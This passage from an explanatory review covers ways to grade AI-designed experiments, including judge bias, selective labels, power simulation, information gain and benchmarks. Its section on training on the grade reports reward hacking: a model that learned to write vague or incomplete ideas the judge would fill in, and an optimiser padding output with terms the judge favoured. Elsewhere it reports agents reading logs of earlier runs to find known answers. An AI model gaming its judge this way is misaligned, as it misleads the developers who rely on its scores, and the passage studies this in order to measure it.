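Both models also correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote each plan, while the human reviewers were right about three-quarters of the time. In explaining their guesses, the models cited features such as exhaustive lists of tools and a standard risk-management step. The rubric rewards naming tools precisely and addressing risks, so part of the difference in scores may come from AI-written plans including what the rubric rewards. But the human reviewers used the same rubric and gave AI plans no such advantage. Nobody carried out the plans, so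 the study can't establish whose scores were right, and its sample of eight projects is small.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found the same pattern in a simulation of writing and reviewing papers. Model reviewers scored model-written papers above human-written papers on the same topic. Human reviewers did not, and they also saw value in some of the human-written papers that the model reviewers kept marking down.

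### Designs that nobody ran

The selective labels problem arises if labels exist only for designs that somebody chose to run, even if every label is correct. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which gave the problem its name, illustrates it with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for certain patients.

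In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system could improve on its loan officers' decisions. Repayment records showed which decision was right when the system would have refused someone the officers had approved, but when it would have approved someone they had refused, there was no record because no loan had been made.

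An evaluator of experimental designs is in the same position. Suppose a laboratory received 100 designs and ran 40 of them. A new grader would also approve 40. The laboratory ran 30 of these, and 24 gave a usable answer. The other 10 were never run, so the grader's success rate could be anywhere from 24 out of 40 (60%) to 34 out of 40 (85%). D'Amour explains that the width of such a range depends on the share of cases that the humans rejected and the AI system would accept. Collecting more records under the same human policy does not narrow the range.

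Wrongful rejections are especially easy to miss when the grader decides which designs are run. Suppose 40 of 100 designs are good, and the grader approves 30 of the good ones and 10 bad ones. The laboratory runs all 40 approved designs, plus a random 6 of the 60 rejected ones, and finds that one of those 6 is good. It has now seen 31 good designs, 30 of which the grader approved, so the grader seems to catch 97% of good designs when it actually catches 75%. Because the 6 were a random tenth of the rejected designs, the laboratory can correct the estimate to 75% by counting the one good design as ten, though an estimate that depends on a single design is very uncertain. If the laboratory runs none of the rejected designs, the grader appears never to reject a good one.

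*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some human decision makers being more lenient than others. An evaluator takes the cases of a very lenient judge, whose many released defendants have known outcomes, and lets the algorithm reject some of them. The evaluator then compares the remaining failures with those of a stricter judge. This works if the judges receive similar cases. Research funders tend to specialise, so the most generous funder may not receive the same kinds of proposals as the others.

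In some cases, the only available labels are expert opinions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether doctors ever see the outcome. When they don't see it, the paper's evaluation uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. A research evaluator could do the same for rejected designs, but the labels would again contain mistakes.

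Si and colleagues avoided most of this problem by assigning ideas at random, regardless of their earlier scores. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish, but only one dropped out because the idea was too vague to carry out. The difficulty from the previous section remains, because the result of one experiment is not a grade for its design. It is much weaker evidence about the design than a loan's repayment is about the decision to lend.

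### One score for the plan and the code

Developers can avoid grading a scientific agent's experimental plan by having the agent code and run the experiment, then scoring the result it reports. That score depends on the agent's programming as well as its planning, which is why *IdeaScientist* (2026) criticises the usual objectives of such end-to-end systems.

Suppose one agent produces a sound plan 80% of the time and implements plans correctly 50% of the time, while another has these figures reversed. If success requires both and the two are independent, each agent succeeds on 40% of its projects. A developer who sees only the 40% can't tell which agent needs help with planning.

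Many different faults can lower an end-to-end score. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, sorts their failures by stage. An agent may omit an important control while planning, extract answers incorrectly in its code, run the experiment on too few samples, or hit a usage limit on an outside service. Only the missing control is clearly a fault in the plan. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) also lists cases where an agent writes code that differs fundamentally from the method in the proposal, so the score reflects a different experiment from the one proposed.

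Agents can make the same mistake about their own work. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method would not work at larger sizes. The cause turned out to be a large matrix that the program didn't need to build. Without the matrix, the method ran and did significantly better than the baseline. A grader that recorded the crash as the outcome would have given a good idea a failing mark.

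In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents' end-to-end results suffered when findings contradicted their initial hypotheses, because the agents struggled to find a new approach or to abandon one that was failing. They handled the engineering well enough to debug their code without help, and experts found their initial hypotheses cogent and interesting.

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) tries to remove execution from its comparison of economics papers written by humans and by AI systems. It reduces each paper to a summary of 120 to 150 words that covers the phenomenon, the gap in knowledge, the question, the strategy for identifying cause and effect, and the claimed contribution. Evaluators never see the results or the quality of the writing. This isolates the idea but discards most of the experimental design, since 150 words leave little room for the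 sample, the measures or the decision rule. To compare whole designs, an evaluator can instead have one fixed implementer run every competitor's designs.

### Training on the grade

A grader's errors matter more once a developer uses its scores to train the system it grades. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a model judge's score *J* into three parts:

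$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here *r* is the true quality of the answer, *B* is the total effect of the judge's biases (such as favoring longer answers), and ε is random noise. Training uses only the score *J*, so a point gained from bias counts as much as a point gained from quality. Reward hacking happens when training increases *B* instead of *r*.

Even without training, choosing the plan with the highest score has a milder version of this effect. Suppose quality and bias vary independently among plans, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and ignore the noise. The best-scoring plan out of 100 will score about 3.5 points above average, but on average only half of that margin comes from quality. If the standard deviation of bias is two points instead, the winner will score about 5.6 points above average, and only a fifth of the margin comes from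 quality. Selection still improves quality on average in both cases. Training can do worse because it changes what the model writes, and the new plans can have more bias and lower quality.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the instructions of the system being evaluated. The judge weighted certain technical terms heavily, so the optimiser made the system open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. This raised the scores without breaking any rule, although the passage added nothing.

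In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose research ideas. A judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question and rewarded it if the central method matched. They report that the model gamed the judge in several ways. Some ideas became extremely long, others vague, and others very specific but irrelevant. The model also learned to leave out the essential part of an idea in a way that led the judge, which could see the abstract, to fill the gap itself and reward the match.

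Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions and eventually had several models debate each idea. They tested the judges on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled by majority vote. The experts agreed with 85% of the approvals from an early judge and all of those from the final one, but 177 examples can't rule out rare errors. Even if the final judge had approved all 177 correctly, its error rate on similar ideas could be as high as 1.7% (the upper 95% limit), and training a model to win the judge's approval tends to make any remaining errors more frequent.

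Human experts also rated the trained model's ideas above those of competing systems on novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, so training on an imperfect reward can still help. But the training probably taught the model little about designing experiments, because the judge was instructed to ignore the choice of datasets, the measures and the experimental setup.

Scores for research ideas can rise without anyone running an experiment. Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, used one small language model both to write research ideas and to judge them. None of the original ideas reached the threshold for a strong idea. After the model rewrote a selection of them, an average of 22 to 24 distinct ideas per trial reached it. The rewriting may have made the ideas better, since the rubric rewarded useful details such as baselines and measures, and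 judges from other model families also favoured the rewritten versions. Nobody tested the ideas, so Zhang rightly limits the claim to scores under this rubric.

There is more direct evidence that unsound work can persuade model judges. In *BadScientist* (2025), model reviewers often recommended accepting fabricated papers, sometimes after raising integrity concerns. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed automated review, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which ratings from reviews written entirely by models clustered together and were worse at distinguishing good papers from bad ones.

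Letting the judge search earlier literature does not necessarily solve this. Li and Chen took 26 early research ideas and paired the version that the original researchers carried out with a rewrite that a language model produced without testing anything. A model judge that saw only the text rated the rewrite better overall in 10 pairs and the researchers' version better in 13, and its answer in the other three depended on the order of presentation. On novelty alone, it favoured the researchers' version by 19 pairs to 3. When a judge could check the novelty claims against earlier literature, the margin shrank to 13 to 9. The judge found recent work similar to the researchers' specific claims, but several claims in the rewrites were too general to match anything, so it did not challenge them. Training a model on that judge's scores would reward vaguer claims.

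## Calculating a design's quality from an assumed or simulated world

An evaluator can grade a design without running it or asking for anyone's opinion by calculating the average Q(*d*) from a model of the world. The model supplies the probabilities that the written plan leaves out. It can be a set of assumptions about the real world, or an artificial world whose rules the evaluator knows because somebody wrote them. The calculation can be exact in both cases, but the grade is reliable only to the extent that the model matches the world in which the design will run.

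### Averaging power over what nobody knows

The design with four training runs per condition has 81% power if the effect is twice the standard deviation of the scores, and 20% if the ratio is 0.8. An evaluator who thinks the two cases equally likely can average them and get about 50%. This average is the expected power:

$$\text{expected power}(d) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,\text{power}(d, \theta)$$

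The scores of 0.69 and 0.32 that two graders gave this design earlier were also expected powers, calculated with different probabilities.

Averaging the power over the two guesses gives a different answer from calculating the power for the average guess. The two ratios average 1.4, for which the usual formula gives 80% power with eight runs per condition. But eight runs would give 98% power in the easy case and 36% in the hard one, so the expected power is only 67%. Raising the expected power to 80% takes 16 runs per condition, because power in the easy case is already close to 100% and nearly all of the improvement has to come from the hard one.

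Expected power also has a ceiling. If there is a 30% chance that deduplication does nothing, no number of runs can raise the probability of correctly detecting an effect above 70%. An evaluator who also wants to credit a correct null result has to check the whole decision rule, which is easiest by simulation.

### Simulating the whole design

The political scientists Blair, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Declaring and diagnosing research designs*, describe a general procedure. The evaluator writes four parts of the design in code, and a computer then carries out the imaginary study many times. For the four-run deduplication design, the parts might be:

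1. Model of the world: deduplication raises accuracy by 1 point. Less repetition accounts for 0.4 points, and the other 0.6 come from advertisements that the program happens to remove. The standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points.
2. Inquiry, meaning the quantity sought: an engineer wants the total effect of the program (1 point), while a researcher wants the effect of repetition alone (0.4 points).
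3. Data strategy: train four models on each version of the text and test them.
4. Answer strategy: subtract one average score from the other and calculate a 95% confidence interval.

The computer draws eight scores from the model of the world, analyses them as the plan prescribes, records the estimate and its interval, and starts again. After, say, 10,000 rounds, the evaluator can read off the design's properties. Bias is the average estimate minus the true value. Power is the share of rounds in which the interval excludes zero. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95%. This example is simple enough to work out on paper what the simulation would show, if the standard deviation is known:

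| Quantity sought | True value | Average estimate | Bias | Coverage, 4 runs per condition | Coverage, 25 runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the program | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Effect of repetition alone | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% | 1% |

For the researcher, the design with 25 runs is much worse than the one with four, because it produces a narrow interval around the wrong number. An evaluator who looked only at power would still prefer the larger design for both purposes, because it raises power from 81% to nearly 100%.

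The same kind of check exposes a weakness in the original ten-model plan that few people would notice by reading its decision rule. The rule treats an effect as negligible if the interval includes zero and stays within one point of it on either side. If deduplication has no effect and the standard deviation is 0.5, the plan correctly reaches that conclusion 77% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.25, the plan can never reach it, because the interval is 3.1 points wide and the allowed range is only two.

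Simulation can also show how much a design exaggerates the gains it detects. If the true gain is 0.4 points, the four-run design detects it only 20% of the time, and the detected gains average about 0.9 points, more than twice the true gain. Convenient assumptions, such as a known standard deviation, are easy to drop in a simulation. If the experimenter has to estimate the standard deviation from the same eight models, the design's 81% power falls to about 65%.

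Blair and colleagues provide free software for all this, and EGAP's *DeclareDesign* page warns that users may be surprised to find fundamental flaws in simple designs. An evaluator who finds a flaw can change the number of runs or the analysis and simulate again. Blair, Coppock and Humphreys (2023) call this step redesign in the subtitle of *Research Design in the Social Sciences*.

Ten thousand rounds estimate the power to within about one percentage point, but only for the world described in the code. The bias from advertisements appears in the table because step 1 included it. If the evaluator had never thought of advertisements, the simulation would have shown no bias and perfect coverage.

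### Expected information gain

Power applies to designs that end in a yes-or-no detection. Expected information gain is more general, because it measures how much any kind of result should reduce uncertainty. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, trace the idea to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley and define it as

$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid d)}\Big[H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, d)]\Big]$$

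Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a list of possibilities with probabilities *p*, it equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty before the experiment, and the second is the uncertainty after seeing result *y*. The symbol in front averages the difference over all the results the design might produce.

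Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and a test points to the wrong one 10% of the time. Whatever the result, the favoured hypothesis now has a probability of 90%. The remaining entropy is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

so the test yields 0.53 bits. A test that errs 40% of the time leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty and yields only 0.03. An experimenter would have to run the weaker test about 40 times, with independent errors, before a majority vote became as reliable as one run of the better test. For someone already 98% sure of the answer, even the better test is worth only 0.05 bits.

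The result also depends on what θ stands for. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the gain can be defined for almost any quantity, including future predictions. In the advertisement example, the four-run design is informative about the program's total effect but much less informative about repetition. The formula doesn't include cost or importance, so an evaluator has to consider them separately.

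For realistic models, the calculation can take a lot of computing. A standard method draws a possible truth, simulates a result from it, and compares the result's probability under that truth with its average probability under many other possible truths. This nests one simulation inside another. The error rates given by Rainforth and colleagues imply that halving the error takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation, though newer methods can close the gap.

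### When the assumed world is wrong

Suppose an evaluator compares two tests of the same pair of hypotheses. The evaluator assumes that test A is wrong 10% of the time and test B 20%, which gives 0.53 bits of information for A and 0.28 for B. In fact A is wrong 40% of the time, so it yields 0.03 bits. The evaluator has ranked a nearly worthless test first by a wide margin, and more careful arithmetic would not change the ranking because the mistake is in the assumed error rate.

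The mistake does further damage once somebody runs test A, because the experimenter will be 90% confident in whichever hypothesis the result favours but right only 60% of the time. A common way to score such a belief is by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true hypothesis. By this score, the experimenter gains 0.85 bits when right and loses 2.32 when wrong, an average loss of 0.42 bits, whereas not running the test would have lost nothing. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a criterion that measures the information an experimenter gains or loses on average by using a model that differs from reality.

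A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can match reality. This is a problem for all statistics, but Rainforth and colleagues explain that it is particularly serious in experimental design because the same model both chooses the data and interprets them. They give straight-line models as an extreme example. If the relation really is a straight line, the most informative measurements of its slope and height are always at the two ends of the range. Someone who assumes a straight line when studying how many times to repeat a text might therefore train models with only 1 and 16 repetitions. If accuracy peaks at four repetitions, those data will not show it.

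Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, used simulations to measure the damage done by a wrong assumed model. The true relation was a curve with one bend. A procedure chose 100 measurements one at a time, always taking the one with the highest expected information gain. They compared it with random sampling over 1,000 simulated experiments. The procedure learned to predict new cases faster than random sampling when the assumed model allowed for a bend, but ended up predicting worse than random sampling when the assumed model was a straight line.

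The same pattern appeared in simulated choices between gambles. The assumed model was the classical theory of rational choice, while the simulated people followed a theory that describes real choices better. Assuming ten times as much noise removed the disadvantage in the straight-line case, almost entirely because the model's predictions became less confident. But it also means an experimenter learns less from the same amount of data.

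*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) explains part of the problem mathematically. Expected information gain does not account for whether the chosen measurements resemble the cases the experimenter wants to predict. It also ignores whether errors from limited data will add to the model's built-in error or partly cancel it. In their experiments, a criterion that accounts for both did better than information gain alone.

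Another approach is to rank designs by their worst case within some range. If test A might err anywhere from 10% to 40% of the time, and test B from 15% to 25%, then A yields at least 0.03 bits and B at least 0.19, so B ranks higher. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) does this for small changes in the prior probabilities. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) allows the whole model to be wrong, and judges each design by the least favourable world within a set distance of the assumed one. At a distance of zero this gives the ordinary expected information gain, and with no limit every design is worthless, because the results could be unrelated to the question.

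The evaluator must still choose the distance. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat it as a modelling choice to make before seeing any data, and *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, lists how to set such limits as an open problem. The review also describes using one model to simulate results and another to analyse them, which would expose the straight-line mistake if the first model allowed for a curve. This helps only if somebody can write a better model. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that its method can match the standard one when the model is right and tends to beat it when the model is wrong, so some protection may be possible with little loss when the model is right. None of these methods can establish that test A errs 40% of the time, because that requires using the test on cases with known answers.

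### BoxingGym: choosing measurements in a world with a known model

Misspecification disappears if the evaluator creates the simulated world as well as the model. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) has ten small simulated worlds based on real scientific models. In one, a disease spreads through a population at a hidden rate, and a scientific agent chooses when to count the infected. In another, the agent chooses where to measure a signal to find its hidden sources. The agent runs up to ten experiments and describes each one in ordinary language.

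Whatever the infection rate, a very early count will find almost nobody infected and a very late one will find almost everybody infected, so counts in between are more informative. Because Gandhi and colleagues know the program that generates the results, they can calculate the expected information gain of any count under the correct model. They draw 100 experiments at random and measure how far the agent's choices fall short of the most informative one, a shortfall they call regret. If the best random experiment would yield 0.9 bits and the agent's choice 0.6, the regret is 0.3.

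This avoids outcome bias, because an agent gets the same score for a good choice whether or not the result is lucky. The best of 100 random experiments has a 63% chance of being in the top 1% of all available experiments, but the very best could still be much better.

Gandhi and colleagues tested six language models. GPT-4o had the lowest regret and predicted new results well in several worlds. Qwen-32B predicted well in some worlds despite higher regret, so a grade based on predictions alone would not have revealed its weaker choices of experiment. After ten experiments, the language models often did better when they weren't told what the world represented. When they were told, they sometimes made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded evenly in all directions from the centre, and kept it when the data contradicted it. Giving GPT-4o a tool for building statistical models did not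 reliably help, partly because GPT-4o chose model forms that were too simple.

These language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but researchers still use the test. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses it to evaluate a newer agent. It leaves out two worlds in which a language model plays the human participants, because those worlds test that language model's preferences. Gandhi and colleagues describe these participants as based on a probabilistic model, whose output the language model puts into words. But if the wording changes the answers, the evaluator no longer knows the world exactly.

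The score also gives no credit for finding out which model is correct. Regret measures information about the unknown numbers in the correct model, and the scoring program has that model built in. The agent doesn't know which model is correct, so a sensible scientist in its place might use an experiment to check whether the signal really fades evenly.

### ARIA's invented laws

In BoxingGym, an agent may recognise a familiar scientific model. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds designed to rule this out, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules that differ from those on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha, who work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, keep the details secret so that developers cannot train models on them.

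Their agent, Albert, runs on whichever language model they want to test and has three to six virtual instruments in each world. One part of it proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses what to test next, and a third carries out the experiment without changing the plan. Albert repeats this for up to 24 hours, stopping earlier if it decides it has found all the rules. Language models then count how many of the true rules appear in its final theory, and people check many of the counts.

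GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that no model found. Scores rose markedly across models released over about six months.

The headline score is generous because Rowstron and Chadha run each model three times in each world and keep the best result. A model that solved a world in 40% of its runs would get full marks there 78% of the time. They also don't deduct points for false rules. As they acknowledge, a model that finds three rules and invents two more can score the same as one that finds three and stops. Because the score counts discoveries, it is an imperfect measure of experiment quality. An agent might discover a rule through many poor experiments or miss it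 after several good ones. The separate roles help here, because readers can often tell from the logs whether Albert failed at proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments or carrying them out.

A second test, the Alloy Benchmark, comes closer to grading experimental choices. Albert must mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material. Measurements are noisy, and Albert loses points for each experiment after the first 15. The final score uses the material's true quality, which Rowstron and Chadha can read from the simulator, so a lucky measurement doesn't raise it. In the version where the agent could write its own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. A real laboratory could count the experiments but would have only noisy measurements of the quality.

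When a simulated world has a known answer, agents can also cheat by finding it. In early runs, some agents looked through logs left by previous attempts, and Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate the runs from each other. ARIA also warns that worlds built with help from language models may give language models an advantage.

### What carries over to real science

A simulated world can test whether an agent changes one thing at a time, repeats a surprising measurement and abandons a hypothesis that the data contradict. Because these habits matter in any laboratory, an agent that lacks them when the instruments always work and five rules explain everything will probably struggle in a real laboratory too. Success is weaker evidence, because the simulation's builder has already done much of the design work by choosing the instruments, making sure that they measure something relevant and deciding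 which actions are possible. Gandhi and colleagues list this among BoxingGym's limitations, together with its neglect of resource constraints and its narrow range of fields.

Even an agent's failure in ARIA's worlds needs careful interpretation, because knowledge of real chemistry is a handicap there but would save many experiments in a real laboratory. Rowstron and Chadha say that their results concern scientific search under controlled hidden rules, not discovery in the real world. Neither they nor Gandhi and colleagues compare an agent's score with its performance in a laboratory, and without such a comparison nobody can say how well the score predicts that performance.

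For the deduplication plan, a simulated world could show whether an agent thinks to train several models per condition, but not whether five are enough, because the builder would have to invent the noise level. Agents could instead look up the results of real experiments in a table, which avoids this problem but covers only experiments that someone has already run.

### Using a randomised trial as the answer

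Real data can also supply a known answer for testing non-randomised designs. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives a treatment, so the groups differ only by luck before treatment starts. In a non-randomised design, people or institutions decide, and the researcher tries to adjust for the differences between groups. If a trial has already measured an effect, an evaluator can apply a non-randomised design to the same question and see how close its estimate comes to the trial's.

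Robert LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986) tested whether non-experimental methods could reproduce the result of a randomised trial. An American employment programme had randomly assigned applicants to receive training or to join a control group, so the trial gave an estimate of the training's effect on earnings. LaLonde kept the trained group but replaced the control group with people from national surveys, then applied the statistical adjustments economists used at the time. Many of them did not reproduce the trial's estimate.

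A researcher could also study deduplication without randomisation, by comparing published models whose developers removed duplicates with those whose developers did not. Developers who remove duplicates probably also filter their text more carefully, so the comparison would tend to make deduplication look better than it is. A controlled experiment like the ten-model plan would show how large this bias is.

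A trial's estimate contains chance error. Suppose a trial finds that training raises earnings by $1,000, a non-randomised study of different people finds $1,600, and each figure has a standard error of $400. The gap of $600 then has a 95% interval from about −$500 to $1,700, so the non-randomised design could be unbiased or badly biased. The two studies must also concern similar people, the same treatment and the same period, or the gap may reflect a real difference in the effect. An analyst who knows the trial's result can also keep adjusting the non-randomised analysis until the two estimates agree.

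One such comparison gives only one result for each method, so grading a method fairly takes many trials. Even then, the grade depends on how people came to receive the treatment. Adjusting for age, schooling and past earnings may work well for a training programme that selects people by those characteristics, but fail for one that people join because they have just lost a job.

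## Comparing a design with a published one or with a rubric

A published paper can also serve as an answer key, because its researchers chose experiments to answer a question and persuaded reviewers that those experiments were adequate. An evaluator can hide the experiments, ask a model to design its own from the rest of the paper, and count how many match the published ones. This is much cheaper than running a randomised trial, and there are enough papers to do it thousands of times. Unlike a trial's result, however, the published design is only one group's choice, not a measured fact about the world.

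### Precision and recall

Suppose a paper has 8 experiments, a model proposes 10, and 3 of the proposals match experiments in the paper. Evaluators usually report two numbers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matching proposals}}{\text{all proposals}} = \frac{3}{10} = 0.30$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{paper's experiments that the model proposed}}{\text{all the paper's experiments}} = \frac{3}{8} = 0.375$$

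Precision falls when the model proposes something the paper did not do, and recall falls when it leaves out something the paper did. F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.33 here.

This arithmetic treats the seven unmatched proposals as mistakes. Suppose experts read them and decide that four are necessary to support the paper's claims. Seven of the ten proposals are now good, so precision is 0.70. There are now 12 necessary experiments and the model proposed 7 of them, so its recall is 0.58. The paper contains only 8 of the 12, so its recall is 0.67. The model now looks almost as thorough as the paper, although its plan has not changed. Even 12 is probably too low, since the experts considered only what this one model proposed.

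The numbers also depend on how finely a model divides its plan. If it splits each of the three matching proposals into two smaller ones, 6 of its 13 proposals match and precision rises from 0.30 to 0.46, even though the experiments are the same.

### What experts thought of the unmatched proposals

*AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of this kind, built from 100 AI papers. Ten experienced doctoral students listed the main experiments in each paper and the reason for each one, and a different expert challenged every list until the two agreed. The model being tested was given only the part of each paper before the experiments, after GPT-4 had deleted the sentences that revealed them (about one in ten). GPT-4o then decided which of the model's proposed experiments matched the list.

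The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none did well. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the two best, found 39% of the papers' experiments (recall), and 28% of its proposals matched one of them (precision). Claude 3.5 Sonnet found slightly more of the experiments (42%), but only 24% of its proposals matched.

For 15 of the papers, three experts then reviewed the proposals that the papers did not contain. They rated 22% of Claude's unmatched proposals as necessary to support the paper's main claim, 31% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 36% of o1-preview's. If these rates held for all 100 papers, about 54% of o1-preview's proposals and about 41% of Claude's would be either in the paper or necessary. The figure for o1-preview is nearly twice its official precision. The answer key therefore made both models look considerably worse than they were. But the experts considered most of the unmatched proposals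 optional or unrelated, so the models' low precision was partly justified.

### An answer key that runs

In AAAR-1.0, the answer key is a list of experiments that a paper reports. In *EXP-Bench*, Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) went further and checked that many of their reference experiments work. They took 461 tasks from 51 AI papers with public code. Where they could find the scripts behind a result, they ran them and compared the output with the paper. For each task, an agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The agent must then design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion.

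A model judge scores the design, the code and the conclusion separately, so a developer can see whether an agent fails at planning or programming. The design score is the share of the reference design's requirements (its variables, constants and procedures) that the agent's plan meets. The best average design score was 20.6%. When Kon and colleagues also checked that the code ran, the top-ranked agent got everything right in 0.5% of the tasks they checked.

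About 16% of the agents' errors involved design variables that were missing or misclassified, which is usually a fault in the plan. Another 7.6% involved "irrelevant" additions, such as an extra neural network or settings that the reference design did not vary. Some additions make an experiment worse by introducing a confounding factor, but testing a second network could show whether a result holds beyond the one network the paper used. Because the judge compares each plan with the reference, a useful addition can lose marks just as a harmful one can.

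The judge and the language model inside the top-ranked agent were both o3-mini. Kon and colleagues would need to repeat the scoring with another judge to rule out bias in that agent's favour.

### Laboratory protocols as pseudocode

Matching is harder still for laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for carrying out an experiment. Steps in the wrong order can ruin the result, but two correct protocols may have few words in common, because one describes in a line what the other describes in several paragraphs. A computer can rarely test a protocol by running it.

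*BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023) therefore turned 100 biology protocols into pseudocode, which is written like a computer program but doesn't have to run. For each protocol, GPT-4 defined a set of functions, such as one for mixing substances, and rewrote the steps as a sequence of those functions. A laboratory scientist then checked every line and found that 59 of the 100 protocols needed no changes.

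The model gets a short description of the protocol and the list of functions, and writes out the steps. Precision and recall measure whether it chose the right functions. O'Donoghue and colleagues score the order by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the model's sequence into the reference, then dividing by the length of the reference. Suppose the reference is "grow the bacteria, add glycerol, freeze" and the model writes "add glycerol, grow the bacteria, freeze". Its precision and recall are perfect, but correcting the order takes two changes in a three-step protocol, an error of 0.67. The error would be the same even if the two swapped steps could safely happen in either order.

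With the function list shuffled, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose functions about equally well, with precision around 92% and recall of 86% to 88%. GPT-4 made fewer ordering errors (0.72 against 0.95). The choice was fairly easy because every function on the list came from the correct protocol. In a separate test, the list also included functions from other protocols, and GPT-4's precision was only 49%. It fell to 33% when those protocols were similar to the correct one. O'Donoghue and colleagues think ambiguity explains part of the low precision. If the reference uses Mix and the model chooses the equivalent MixSubstance, the choice is marked wrong.

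They also asked GPT-4 whether the reference or a version written by a model fitted the description better. It chose the reference only slightly more often than chance. Either the models' versions were mostly correct or GPT-4 couldn't recognise their errors, and the test can't show which.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested one protocol in the lab. GPT-4 had combined functions from existing protocols into new instructions for growing *E. coli* overnight and storing it in glycerol at −80 °C. The researchers followed them, and the thawed bacteria grew. This is much better evidence for that protocol than an overlap score would be, but the procedure was routine and they tested only one. To find out whether protocols with higher scores work more often, they would have to run many, including some with low scores. A protocol is also only part of an experimental design, so even a perfect score would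 not show that the experiment had enough samples or a suitable control.

### SCOPE

SCOPE, the test presented in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, compares whole designs in more detail. It starts from more than 5,200 papers at three leading machine-learning conferences and keeps 300, ranked by the popularity of their code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They cover 19 research areas. A model receives a paper's aims, related work and proposed method, but none of its experiments, and must produce a plan with six parts:

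- main experiments, which test the paper's central claims
- ablation studies, which remove one component at a time
- analysis experiments, such as how much the results depend on the method's settings
- datasets
- baselines, the existing methods to compare with
- metrics, the measures of performance

GPT-5.2 compares the plan with the paper's design and gives each of six parts 0 to 5 points. A part gets zero if it has a fatal flaw, such as an invented dataset or baseline, a metric that does not suit the task, or a violation of a stated constraint. The other parts keep their points, so a plan with an unsuitable metric can still get a respectable total.

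The models' total scores averaged 14.81 out of 30. The table shows the two best models and the weakest, all without web search.

| Part | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.2 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiments | 3.19 | 3.91 | 2.18 |
| Ablation studies | 3.99 | 3.60 | 2.44 |
| Analysis experiments | 4.62 | 3.92 | 2.68 |
| Datasets | 2.01 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Baselines | 2.27 | 2.15 | 1.59 |
| Metrics | 2.54 | 2.45 | 1.86 |
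| Total | 18.62 | 18.22 | 12.55 |

The totals look worse than they are because a part that matches the paper generally gets four points, and one that improves on it gets five. A model that reproduced the paper's design exactly would get about 24 points, so Claude's 18.62 is about 78% of the paper's score.

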